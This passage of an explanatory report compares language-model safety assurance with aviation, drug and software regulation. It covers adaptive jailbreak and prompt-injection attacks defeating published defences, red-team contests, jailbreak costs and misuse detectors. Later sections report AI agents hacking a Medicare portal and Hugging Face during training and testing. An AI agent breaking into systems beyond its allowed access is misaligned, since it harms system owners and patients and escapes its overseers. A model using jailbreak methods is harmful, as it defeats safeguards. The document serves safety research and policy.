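In practice, an attacker's attempts aren't independent. One wording of a request may never work, however often an attacker repeats it. But attackers change the wording, and one who learns from each refusal should do better than one who keeps repeating the same request.

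The developer can also cut the attacker off. If each try carries a 1% chance that the developer closes the account, the attacker's chance of succeeding first is only

0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.01) ≈ 9%

The attacker would then need about 31 accounts for a 95% chance. This makes account checks valuable, although they don't protect a model whose weights anyone can download.

When attackers share a method, the search time is spread across everyone who uses it. If an expert spends seven hours finding a method and 1,000 people use it, the search took about 25 seconds per user. Worn aircraft parts don't fail like this, because a cracked bolt on one aircraft doesn't cause bolts on other aircraft to crack.

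### Defences that passed fixed tests and then failed

Researchers who invent a defence often test it on a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 recent defences, adapting their methods to each one. Some of the defences were designed to stop jailbreaks, and others to stop prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in an email, file or web page that a model reads while working for somebody else.

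In most of the automated attacks, a program proposed an input, scored the result and used the best attempts to propose better ones. The researchers gave it plenty of computing time and checked its successes by hand, because an attack program can learn to fool an automatic grader. These were some of the results:

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Added text that keeps the model on the user's task | Above 95% |
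| Circuit Breakers | Training on examples of attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate filter | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate filter | 71% |
| MELON | A second run that checks the first for planted instructions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. For most of the 12 defences, the inventors had reported attack success rates near zero. The tests varied from one defence to another, so the table can't be used to rank them.

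Nasr and colleagues also held an online contest with more than 500 participants. On a selection of the cases, the search program succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants as a group succeeded every time. A single contestant might not have matched that, but if attackers share what they find, the developer has to worry about the group's result.

A commercial service would be harder to attack than these figures suggest. The program could see how confident each filter was, which a company can keep hidden, and the researchers mostly tested one defence at a time. They still got past several guardrails combined, and they recommend filters mainly as protection against unskilled attackers. Their evidence is strongest against relying on a fixed test, because a success rate of 1% or 2% for a list of old attacks predicted almost nothing about how often new ones would succeed.

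### Public contests

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack filters it had built to block questions about chemical weapons. Over about a week, 339 people tried in more than 300,000 chats to get answers to eight forbidden questions. Four participants got answers to all eight, and one of them used a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many requests.

The filters therefore stopped almost 99% of the participants, an impressive average given that all of them were trying to break in. But a single universal jailbreak would have let everyone else get past the filters if its finder had published it instead of reporting it to Anthropic.

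The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, helped run a larger contest with the company Gray Swan. Participants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. Only about 3.4% of attempts succeeded, yet every model failed. At that rate, an attacker making 100 independent attempts would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

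### The effort a jailbreak takes

If skilled attackers can break every model, how much work they need is more informative than whether they succeed. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in late 2025, said that AISI's experts had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested. It also compared two leading systems released six months apart. The experts needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first system, using a publicly known weakness. The second took them more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required them to invent a new method.

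The improvement was uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the leader of UK AISI's testing team, reported that getting past a model's safeguards took five hours for biological misuse, one of the dangers companies guard against most heavily, and ten minutes for other harmful content. It also estimated that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models weren't reliably safer. A model's score on a difficult science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack. UK AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much work companies put into their defences.

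The 2026 figures concern cyberattacks, so they can't extend the biological comparison. The institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied, including in tasks where the model acts over many turns, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In May, Davies's team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. By then the institute had also published an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so finding a jailbreak may come to take fewer hours of human work.

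An ordinary attacker would probably need longer than these experts. In earlier tests for biological misuse, OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of its safeguards, versions of models with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of the models that monitor for abuse. OpenAI also switched off some protections so testers could examine others. The figures measure how long a well-informed specialist needs, which is useful for comparing models but doesn't predict when the first successful crime will happen.

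FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures the cost of attacking a model in dollars. For the ranking announced in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), it combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks per model. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as chemical weapons.

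| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | Above $14,200 |

The two zeros don't show that the models are secure. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, says the test deliberately leaves out attackers who adjust each attempt after a refusal, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*. Such attackers had already succeeded against GPT-5.6. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, writes that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before release, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the jailbreaks it learned of, but UK AISI expected further work to find similar ones. FAR.AI tested the model after these fixes, which may partly explain its result.

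OpenAI had itself spent more than 700,000 hours of computing time on graphics chips looking for universal jailbreaks. Its next model, GPT-6 Astra, refuses 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each try were refused independently at these rates, an attacker would need about 34 tries instead of six for a 95% chance of success. This is progress, and filters and account checks add to it, but an attacker could still make 34 tries in an afternoon.

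### Counting the attacker's computing work

Cryptographers rate a cipher by the amount of computation needed to break it. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to language models by counting the arithmetic operations an attacker uses before half of a set of harmful requests succeed. It covers ten small models and three kinds of attack. These range from using ready-made templates, which takes the least computation, to searching for an effective input with the model's own weights, which takes the most.

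| Model | Templates (trillions of operations) | Search using the weights (trillions of operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 8.2 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 22.8 | 399.7 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 21.2 | Not reached within ten steps |
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights, with extra safety training | 24.5 | 189.0 |

Breaking the larger Qwen2.5 model by searching took 20 times as much computation as breaking the smaller one, mostly because the larger model has 14 times as many weights and so needs about 14 times as many operations to process each word. An attacker who uses templates avoids most of that increase.

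Extra safety training made Qwen3 slightly harder to attack with templates but easier to attack by searching. A developer who tested only templates would have missed the second effect. The effort needed to attack the same model also varied up to fivefold between categories of harm, so an average over categories can hide one that is easy to attack.

All of these attacks take very little computation by the standards of cryptography. Running the full search against 200 harmful requests took three to ten hours on one chip, or about one to three minutes per request. The measure also leaves out attacks devised by people, who beat the search program in the contest that Nasr and colleagues held. Measuring computation is a better way to compare models than using a success rate alone, but a high figure applies only to the attacks that someone tried.

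### Whether attackers can be given probabilities

A defender of average-case assurance can accept all this evidence and still object to the conclusion, because few users attack the model and most of those who succeed do no damage with the answer. The developer could therefore estimate the expected harm by multiplying the number of attackers by the rate at which they succeed and the rate at which success leads to harm.

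Suppose a service has 100 million users and one in a million wants to use it for a serious crime. If 10% of those 100 people defeat the safeguards in a year, and 1% of the successful ones have the skill and materials to go further, the expected number of crimes is

100 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1 per year

In a related argument, OpenAI says it expects that a person trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help, and that a serious cyberattack would take dozens to hundreds of turns. If a cyberattack takes 50 turns and each needs its own jailbreak, which works 90% of the time, the chance of getting through all of them without a refusal is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%.

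A universal jailbreak weakens this protection. If one method works on 99.9% of turns, the chance that it works on all 50 is about 95%. OpenAI recognizes the difference and concentrates on blocking universal jailbreaks. If attackers shared a universal jailbreak, the 10% in the first calculation would also rise towards 100%, and the expected number of crimes would increase up to tenfold.

Terrorism analysts have argued over the same kind of calculation. After September 11, 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security had to divide its money among defences against many possible attacks. For bioterrorism it used event trees, which break an attack into steps and give each step a probability. Experts supplied the probabilities, including those of the terrorists' own choices. In 2008 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government, criticized the department for using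 experts' probabilities to represent the decisions of intelligent opponents.

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended the method in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. They held that a probability expresses what the defender knows, so it can describe an opponent's choice as well as a pump failure. They accepted that terrorists adapt, and saw event trees as one tool among several, including game theory. They made a strong practical case that a government can't protect every target, and that imagining the worst for each one doesn't help it choose which to protect.

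Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argued that even unbiased, well-trained experts can give misleading numbers because attackers act on information the defender doesn't have. They recommended choosing defences that do reasonably well across a range of things the attackers might know.

Suppose experts judge that a route into a building has a 5% chance of being open this year, and that there is a 5% chance of an attack by that route. Multiplying these estimates gives a 0.25% chance of a successful attack. But if the attacker can check the route in advance, and attacks if and only if it is open, then both estimates are correct and the chance of a successful attack is 5%, twenty times higher. The analyst who multiplied the estimates treated dependent events as independent, the same mistake an aircraft engineer makes by overlooking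 a shared cause of failure.

People who jailbreak models are usually in this attacker's position, because they can test a method on harmless variations before relying on it. Someone with the patience and training to defeat safeguards may well have the patience and training to carry out the crime, but the developer's calculation above also treats the two abilities as unrelated.

On this evidence, each side is right about different attackers. When attacks are common, defenders can learn how attackers as a group behave, as EPSS does for software flaws, and a developer could make similar forecasts for fraud or harassment. There is no comparable record for rare, well-prepared attackers aiming at a catastrophe. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* adds that most organizations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, so any probabilities would cover an incomplete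 list. Such estimates can help a developer decide where to focus its effort, but they are too weak to certify that a model is safe from this kind of attacker.

### Aviation under attack

Aviation's target of one failure in a billion flight hours assumes that nobody is trying to cause the failure, and the FAA leaves sabotage out of the calculation. Multiplying the failure rates of a model's refusal training and its filter to estimate how often both will fail relies on the same assumption, but an attacker will look for inputs that defeat both.

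The single-failure rule is more useful against attackers who adapt than the probability target. A developer following the rule would assume that an attacker has already beaten any one safeguard, and would ask whether a catastrophe could follow. OpenAI partly applies this rule by training its models' refusals of biological requests separately from its filters, so that the two are less likely to share a weakness.

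But if one jailbreak can get past both the model and the filter, they would count as one safeguard under the rule. Every universal jailbreak that UK AISI found against a complete set of protections would show a violation of the rule if the harm were catastrophic. To comply, a developer would need a barrier that doesn't depend on recognizing dangerous text. For example, it could give the most sensitive abilities only to people whose identity and work it has checked.

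### Drug regulation under attack

Trials with cooperative patients can't show what people who want to misuse a drug will do. Even a tablet designed to resist misuse may only lead people to misuse another drug, as when many OxyContin users turned to heroin.

Attackers can switch models too, and more easily. According to FAR.AI's ranking, someone refused by Claude Fable 5 could look for a jailbreak on Grok 4.5 for about $58. If a developer reports less misuse of its own model, the misuse may only have moved to other models. Drug regulators ask whether harm fell across the whole population. That is the right question here too, but answering it would require developers to share records of misuse.

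Attackers who switch to another model are less of a problem when that model is worse at the task. In late 2025, UK AISI estimated that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Strong safeguards on the leading models can therefore delay wide access to a dangerous ability, and hospitals, software makers and governments can use the time to prepare. If they do, the delay is a good reason for one company to improve its defences even if others don't.

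### Software security under attack

Software engineers have assumed an opponent from the start, and their approach holds up best of the three against attackers who adapt. They don't treat an attack as unlikely just because ordinary users would never try it. They pay outsiders to break their products, and they expect the attacker to know how a defence works. Developers of language models have already borrowed much of this, including contests to break a system and measures of how much effort an attack takes.

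The strongest results in software security, such as those for encryption and seL4, don't carry over to language models, because nobody has a definition of a harmful answer as exact as the ones those results rely on. Nasr and colleagues point out that a failed attack doesn't prove that a defence is secure. A developer can therefore claim at most that attackers with stated skills, access and time didn't succeed.

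Repairs are also more exact in ordinary software. Once engineers found the cause of Log4Shell, they could disable the feature that fetched outside code and confirm that it no longer ran. A jailbreak has no faulty line of code to remove, so the developer retrains the model or extends a filter, then checks that the reported attack and close variants no longer work. OpenAI, for example, retested GPT-6 Astra on jailbreaks from earlier rounds. Passing such a test shows that those attacks no longer work, but a new wording may exploit the same weakness.

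A stricter filter may also stop people with good reasons to ask. OpenAI says its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, but admits that they also hinder harmless users. It lets those users send a blocked request to a less capable model. Many successful attacks in the study by Nasr and colleagues looked harmless out of context, so a filter strict enough to catch them would have rejected many more honest requests.

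## How general-purpose use affects each approach

People ask a language model the same question for very different purposes, so a filter that blocks dangerous requests also blocks honest ones. People also use aircraft, drugs and operating systems in ways their makers didn't plan for. Aviation authorities forbid such uses, and drug regulators leave them to doctors. Makers of operating systems promise a few protections that should hold whatever the customer does.

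### How each industry bounds use

The FAA certifies an airliner for stated conditions. eCFR's *Operating Limitations and Information*, part of the online text of US federal regulations, lists limits that include speed, weight, balance, crew size, air temperature and altitude. eCFR's *Civil aircraft flight manual, marking, and placard requirements* prohibits operating an aircraft outside the limits in its approved flight manual. One narrow exception lets a helicopter taking off from a platform over water pass briefly through a forbidden combination of height and speed, but only if it could ditch there safely.

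The probability targets apply within these approved conditions, and the FAA leaves out time in storage or the repair shop. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, add that the FAA certifies only aircraft, engines and propellers. It assesses software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft.

Drug approvals also cover a stated use, but doctors often prescribe off-label. *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006) estimated that 21% of the use of 160 common drugs in 2001 was off-label, and that 73% of this off-label use had little or no scientific support. About 15% of all use of these drugs therefore had neither FDA approval nor strong evidence. *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs* (Bodie, 2021), a report for Congress, cites other estimates of the off-label share, ranging from 12% to 38%.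 The share is hard to measure because doctors don't have to write the reason on a prescription.

Off-label prescribing can be good medicine, for instance when a child needs a drug tested only in adults. Eguale, Buckeridge and colleagues (2016), in *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events*, followed 46,021 patients in Quebec and found 12.5 harms per 10,000 person-months for approved uses and 19.7 for off-label ones. After statistical adjustment, off-label uses without strong evidence carried a 54% higher risk than approved uses. Off-label uses with strong evidence had an estimated 10% higher risk than approved uses, a difference that could easily be chance. The evidence behind a use seems to matter more than its approval, although doctors may also try unproven uses on patients who are already more likely to suffer harm.

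An off-label prescription shifts much of the responsibility to the doctor. The FDA tells patients in *Understanding Unapproved Use of Approved Drugs "Off Label"* that it has not found the drug safe and effective for an unapproved use. States license doctors and oversee their work. *Off-Label Use*, guidance from the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, says a doctor's decision has to match what similarly trained practitioners would do. The maker is still responsible for how it promotes the drug. In 2018 AstraZeneca settled a case in which Texas accused it of promoting Seroquel, an antipsychotic labelled for adults, for use in children.

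This arrangement gives makers little reason to test off-label uses. *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending* (Kadiyala, Chenoweth and Watanabe, 2025) estimates that at least 85% of the 24 million trazodone prescriptions that Americans filled in 2019 were off-label. The FDA has approved trazodone only for depression, but doctors mostly prescribe it for insomnia. Spending on it for insomnia was about $195 million that year, ten times the $19 million that trials for FDA approval typically cost. If a trial had found no benefit, the makers would have lost most of their sales.

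An operating system such as Windows runs almost any program the computer's owner installs, and nobody certifies each use. Its maker promises to protect certain boundaries, such as the one between two users' files. When someone reports a flaw in Windows, Microsoft asks whether it violates the intent of a security boundary or security feature, and whether it is severe enough to fix. A program that reads another user's passwords breaks such a boundary, but many harmful uses break none, such as typing a blackmail letter in a word processor.

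Certification of operating systems works in a similar way. The National Information Assurance Partnership's *Protection Profile for General Purpose Operating Systems* (2022), a US government standard, is organized around threats and assumptions instead of a list of approved programs. The threats include attacks over the network, eavesdropping, and attacks by software already on the machine. The standard also assumes a "proper user", who is neither hostile nor wilfully negligent, but a language model developer can't assume that about users.

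### What is missing for a language model

Aviation's rate per flight hour works because an hour of flight is much the same on every large jet. An hour of language model use can vary widely. If a chatbot and a coding agent (a model that carries out long programming tasks by itself) each caused ten equally severe harms in a week, which one had the higher harm rate could depend on whether we counted harms per hour or per token (a word piece that a model reads or writes).

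| | Chatbot | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Use in the week | 1 million conversations, each 3 minutes and 500 tokens | 10,000 tasks, each 2 hours and 100,000 tokens |
| Harms per million tokens | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Harms per 1,000 conversations or tasks | 0.01 | 1 |
| Harms per 1,000 hours | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The agent causes half as many harms per token as the chatbot, but two and a half times as many per hour and a hundred times as many per task. If faster chips halved the time for each task, the agent's harms per hour would double, even though its harms per task stayed the same. The best unit is probably a task of a stated kind, such as answering one medical question, because that is what the user wants done. But the developer then needs a list of the kinds of task and a separate rate for each.

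The mix of tasks isn't stable either. Suppose 2% of conversations are about medicine and one in 1,000 of those contains a serious error, compared with one in 100,000 of the rest. The average is

0.02 × 10^-3 + 0.98 × 10^-5 ≈ 3 × 10^-5

If medical questions grow to 10% of conversations, the average rises nearly fourfold, to about 11 × 10^-5, with no change to the model. The way drugs are used also shifts. Kadiyala and colleagues cite a finding that off-label use made up as much as 43% of prescriptions within six months of a drug's approval. A doctor has to approve each of those prescriptions, whereas a chatbot user can start a new use mid-conversation.

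Without a list of uses, the developer of a general-purpose model can't list every hazard. Safety engineers begin by describing the surroundings in which a system will work and what it has to do there, then look for circumstances that could cause harm. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the model's developer can hardly do this, because it usually doesn't know the surroundings or the other components of the system. That work falls to the companies that build applications on the model.

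Even a physical machine's hazards depend on where it is used. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) compares the same humanoid robot in a care home and in a factory. In the care home, engineers have to limit the force it uses on frail people who may move unpredictably. In the factory, the most important protection may be a way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance staff approach. The paper also describes an electric car motor that was hard to assess separately from the car, because carmakers could install it in several configurations, such as one on each wheel or one on the rear axle. A language model can be built into larger systems in far more ways than the motor can.

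### One chemistry answer, three readers

Aviation's limits depend on how severe a failure would be, but the harm a language model's answer can cause depends on who reads it. Suppose someone asks what happens when bleach mixes with acid. The correct answer is that the mixture gives off chlorine, a poisonous gas, so people should keep the two apart.

| Reader | Correct answer | Wrong answer: "It's harmless" | Refusal |
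|---|---|---|---|
| Student preparing for an exam | Learns some chemistry | Loses a mark | Opens a textbook |
| Plant operator deciding whether two tanks can share a pipe | Keeps them separate | Could kill workers and neighbours | May guess |
| Poisoner | Learns of a possible weapon | May drop the idea | Looks elsewhere |

The operator's case is realistic. In 2016, a delivery through the wrong connection mixed sulphuric acid with a bleach solution at a factory in Atchison, Kansas, and more than 140 people sought medical attention.

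A student, a plant operator and a poisoner may all type the same question. Under aviation's severity classes, a wrong answer would have no safety effect for the student but could be catastrophic for the operator. A correct answer is dangerous if it goes to the poisoner. Asking users for their reasons helps little, because the poisoner can claim to run a plant.

An average-case assessment weights each group of readers by its size. Suppose a million people ask, including 10,000 operators and ten poisoners. If one operator in 1,000 would injure somebody without the answer, answering prevents ten injuries. Bleach bottles carry the same warning, so the answer might enable only one of the ten poisoners to injure somebody, and answering is clearly better. Refusing would be better if the request were for detailed instructions for making a nerve agent, which few honest people need and poisoners can't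 easily find.

No response to the bleach question meets a worst-case standard that covers every reader, because answering may help the poisoner and refusing may leave the operator in danger. A developer who wants to make a worst-case claim therefore has to choose which harms it covers.

### Whether a model can be safe apart from its use

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that testing a model by itself can't settle most questions about misuse:

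1. Whether an output causes harm usually depends on what someone does with it.
2. The model usually lacks that information, and a malicious user can withhold it.
3. A model that tries to prevent misuse will therefore help some malicious users, refuse many honest ones, or both.
4. Most defences against misuse therefore belong outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output.

Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The model never receives the harmful web page or file, so it could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses can deal with the harmful page or file directly.

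Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions for sexual images of children and for copyrighted text that a model has memorized, since these are a problem whatever the user does with them. They also accept that a developer may reasonably block all nude images, because that inconveniences honest users much less than blocking all emails would. A model can therefore enforce a useful rule without knowing anyone's purpose, provided that refusing everyone does little harm to honest users. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, similarly argues that some protections belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements don't help anyone choose. The nerve agent example is a good case for refusal by the model.

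The argument is also weaker for agents than for chatbots. An agent that breaks into a computer can observe the target and the damage it is doing, but it may not know whether the owner hired the user to test the computer's security.

Manheim's essay *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* raises a more basic objection. Engineers check a product against requirements that it could fail. For example, they rate a metal rod for a certain load, time and range of temperatures, and reject it if it bends too far. Language models have no comparable statement of what they must not do and where people must not use them. Red-teaming can check for known kinds of failure, but the model has no standard to pass. Manheim concludes that a released model is unsafe unless its developer has said what people can safely use it for, verified this against a relevant standard, and told them not to use it for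 anything else.

A commenter replied that a rod in a car is equally strong whether or not anyone has written a standard for it. This is correct, so a missing standard leaves a model's safety unknown but does not show that the model is unsafe. Manheim answered that his main concern was how confidently people claim a model is safe, and his argument holds on that point. A developer could meet much of his demand by publishing limits and the tests behind them. That would not solve the problem Narayanan and Kapoor describe, because a poisoner would ignore the limits.

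### Certifying narrow applications

Regulators could certify applications instead of models, much as the FAA certifies aircraft instead of software. For example, the maker of a hospital tool that turns doctors' notes into discharge letters for patients knows who will use it, can count letters as the exposure unit, and can list hazards such as a wrong dose. The maker can also require a doctor to check each letter. If the tool gets a dose wrong in one letter in 1,000 and doctors catch 90% of these errors, one letter in 10,000 reaches a patient with a wrong dose. By the rule of three, 30,000 checked letters with no remaining wrong doses would support a claim that the rate is at most one in 10,000.

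Staff may still use the tool off-label, for example by asking it to recommend a dose. The maker can prevent some of this by restricting the tool's input to notes in a fixed format, but this makes the product less flexible.

Certifying applications one at a time can also miss a weakness they share. McDermid and colleagues suggest checking the safeguards around AI models for shared failures, as aircraft engineers do with backup systems. Applications built on the same model need this check too. If 500 certified products run on one model, an update to that model could introduce the same error into all of them at once. Their makers would have to retest the products after each update or keep using the old version.

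The largest gap is the general chatbot, which people can ask medical or legal questions without going through a certified application. Its developer earns money from these uses whether or not anyone has tested them, as trazodone's makers do from its use for insomnia. Regulators could apply the drug rule and forbid developers to advertise a model for uses they haven't tested. This would make the advertising more honest, but people would still ask these questions, usually with no professional responsible for the answer.

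### Setting limits only for named severe harms

Developers' frontier frameworks, their published policies on the most dangerous abilities, take an approach closer to the one used for operating systems. They name a few severe harms and set limits that apply however the model is ordinarily used. When McDermid and colleagues reviewed these frameworks in January 2025, Google DeepMind's covered biological threats, cyberattacks, models that acquire resources to run more copies of themselves, and models that greatly speed up AI research. OpenAI's covered cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. The developer has to list only the uses that could lead to a named harm.

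McDermid and colleagues point out that the abilities in Google DeepMind's framework aren't hazards in the engineering sense, because their risk or benefit depends on the application. A model that can acquire computers to run copies of itself might use them to attack a power grid, look for signs of cancer or draw pictures of cats. Which harms a framework covers is also a matter of judgement. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, and five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own.

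These frameworks also leave out most everyday harm. Bloomfield and Rushby make this objection to the commitments AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, which they consider too focused on malicious users of future systems. They are concerned about errors in narrow products, work that gets worse because people rely on mediocre systems, and a flood of poor information that weakens trust in institutions, all of which can happen without an attacker.

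Certified applications and limits on severe harms would together cover part of the chemistry example. A certified safety tool could protect the plant operator, and a limit on chemical weapons could stop the model from explaining how to make a nerve agent. But neither would cover a person who asks a general chatbot how to poison one relative, because the chatbot isn't a certified tool and a single murder is far below the thousands of deaths or injuries in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. For the same reasons, neither would cover someone who gets bad advice about cleaning products and fills a bathroom with chlorine. Developers train their models to refuse to help with the poisoning and to warn about the chlorine, but they write those rules themselves and seldom state how often a model may break them.

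## Monitoring, disclosure and repair after a language model is released

Drug regulators and software makers both accept that a product will have unknown faults when it goes on sale, and rely on finding and fixing them later. For this approach to keep a language model safe, someone has to notice a failure, tell the people who can act on it, change the model or the system around it, and check that the change works. In 2026, OpenAI's models broke into an Australian government health portal and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Both break-ins happened during OpenAI's own training or testing, so monitoring only public use would have missed them.

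### What a developer can see in its logs

A developer that hosts its model can record every request and answer, so it can know how many people used the model. Drug regulators lack that number for a medicine when they count spontaneous reports of side effects. But the developer usually doesn't learn what happened after the model answered. If a chatbot tells somebody the wrong dose of a medicine, the log contains the answer but not whether the person took that dose.

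Nobody can read 100 million conversations a day, so developers use automatic detectors. Suppose 100 of those conversations are part of a serious crime. A detector that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest produces 99 real alarms and about 100,000 false ones. If a second, more careful check keeps 95% of the real alarms and removes 99% of the false ones, about 94 real and 1,000 false alarms remain, which a team of reviewers could handle. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes this two-stage arrangement in Anthropic's filters against jailbreaks, which run a check that needs little compute on all traffic and one that needs more on suspicious exchanges.

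Detectors also go out of date. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) trained a detector on one month of labelled conversations and ran it on the next nine months. It got worse as developers blocked old jailbreaks and users invented new ones. Retraining it weekly on its own labels, with no new human labels, cut the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3%, while it wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless conversations. This worked because jailbreaks changed slowly. If attackers automate their search for new ones, a detector that learns from its own labels may fall behind.

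The same researchers tried a second method that needs no examples of the new jailbreak. It replaces a suspicious request with a known harmful one, keeps the surrounding wording, and checks whether the model now complies. This method missed more jailbreaks overall than the first detector, but it found some of a kind that the first detector had no examples of.

Neither method helps much when every message looks innocent. In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state was using its coding agent to attack about 30 organizations. The attackers split the work into small technical tasks and told the model that it was working for a security firm. Anthropic could recognize the campaign only from the pattern across many requests, and took about ten days to map it and close the accounts. If an attacker spread the tasks across several developers' models,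 each developer would see only part of the pattern. Under some business contracts, the developer also keeps no record of the customer's conversations.

### Published weights

A developer that publishes its model's weights gets no logs from the people who run them and can't take the weights back. In early 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers. Within about a week, somebody had posted them for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove the copies, but other copies kept circulating.

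Publishing a repaired version of an open model helps honest users, for example if the old one made mistakes about medicines, but it doesn't stop misuse. A hospital installs a software patch to protect itself from attackers, but a patch that makes a model refuse requests about weapons works only if the would-be attacker installs it. Websites can stop offering the old version and cloud companies can refuse to run it, which makes the attacker's work a little harder. Johnson & Johnson could collect most of the Tylenol on sale, and each capsule it missed could poison only one person, whereas one remaining copy of a model can be duplicated for everyone who wants it.

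Recalling a model is difficult even inside one company. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the family of models involved by 23 July 2026. It then found another version still running and shut that down on 29 July.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. There it found a way to make the server carry out its instructions. It read parts of the program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Documents that the government later gave to parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* summarizes, give these dates in Australian time:

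| Event | Date | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gets into the portal | 19 June | |
| OpenAI's security team has a record of it | By 12 August | Up to 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | 29 |
| Services Australia confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 15 September | 5 |

Detection took the longest. OpenAI found its agent's breach of an Australian government health portal only because it was searching the records of billions of training and test runs after the Hugging Face break-in. The Australian government hadn't noticed the breach and is investigating why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have become known without the company's email.

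The 29 days before that email are harder to excuse. Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and now thought it better to tell people early, even with partial information. The email also went to an address for tips from the public, where staff read it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it arrived. An engineer who finds a flaw in Log4j knows to contact Apache, but OpenAI and the Australian government had no agreed channel for reporting that an AI agent had broken in.

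OpenAI has since changed its procedures. Kwon told the hearing that an alarm now goes off if a model in training uses the internet in a way it shouldn't, and that OpenAI had reported another hack to the New South Wales government within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. OpenAI is still searching records back to November 2025. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the search costs more than $500,000 a day and uses about 7,000 graphics chips. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations worldwide. Anthropic said it had checked hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of Australian government sites.

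### Who should receive a report

Outsiders often find failures first, and software companies have long paid them to report flaws through bug bounties. AI developers have extended the practice to some jailbreaks. In May 2025, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of filters it hadn't yet released. Such programmes usually cover a few dangers that the developer has chosen, and are often open only to people it has invited.

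Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, propose something closer to coordinated disclosure in software. Their proposal has three parts:

1. Researchers would file reports in a standard form, identifying the system and version, describing the flaw and how to reproduce it, and naming the policy it violates. They would also follow agreed rules while testing.
2. Developers would accept reports on a wide range of flaws, and promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith.
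3. A shared centre would pass each report to every company it may affect.

Researchers need the promise of protection because many developers' terms of use forbid attempts to get past safeguards, so a researcher who reports a jailbreak may lose an account for finding it. The shared centre matters because the same jailbreak often works on several companies' models, and if only one company hears of it, the other companies' users remain exposed.

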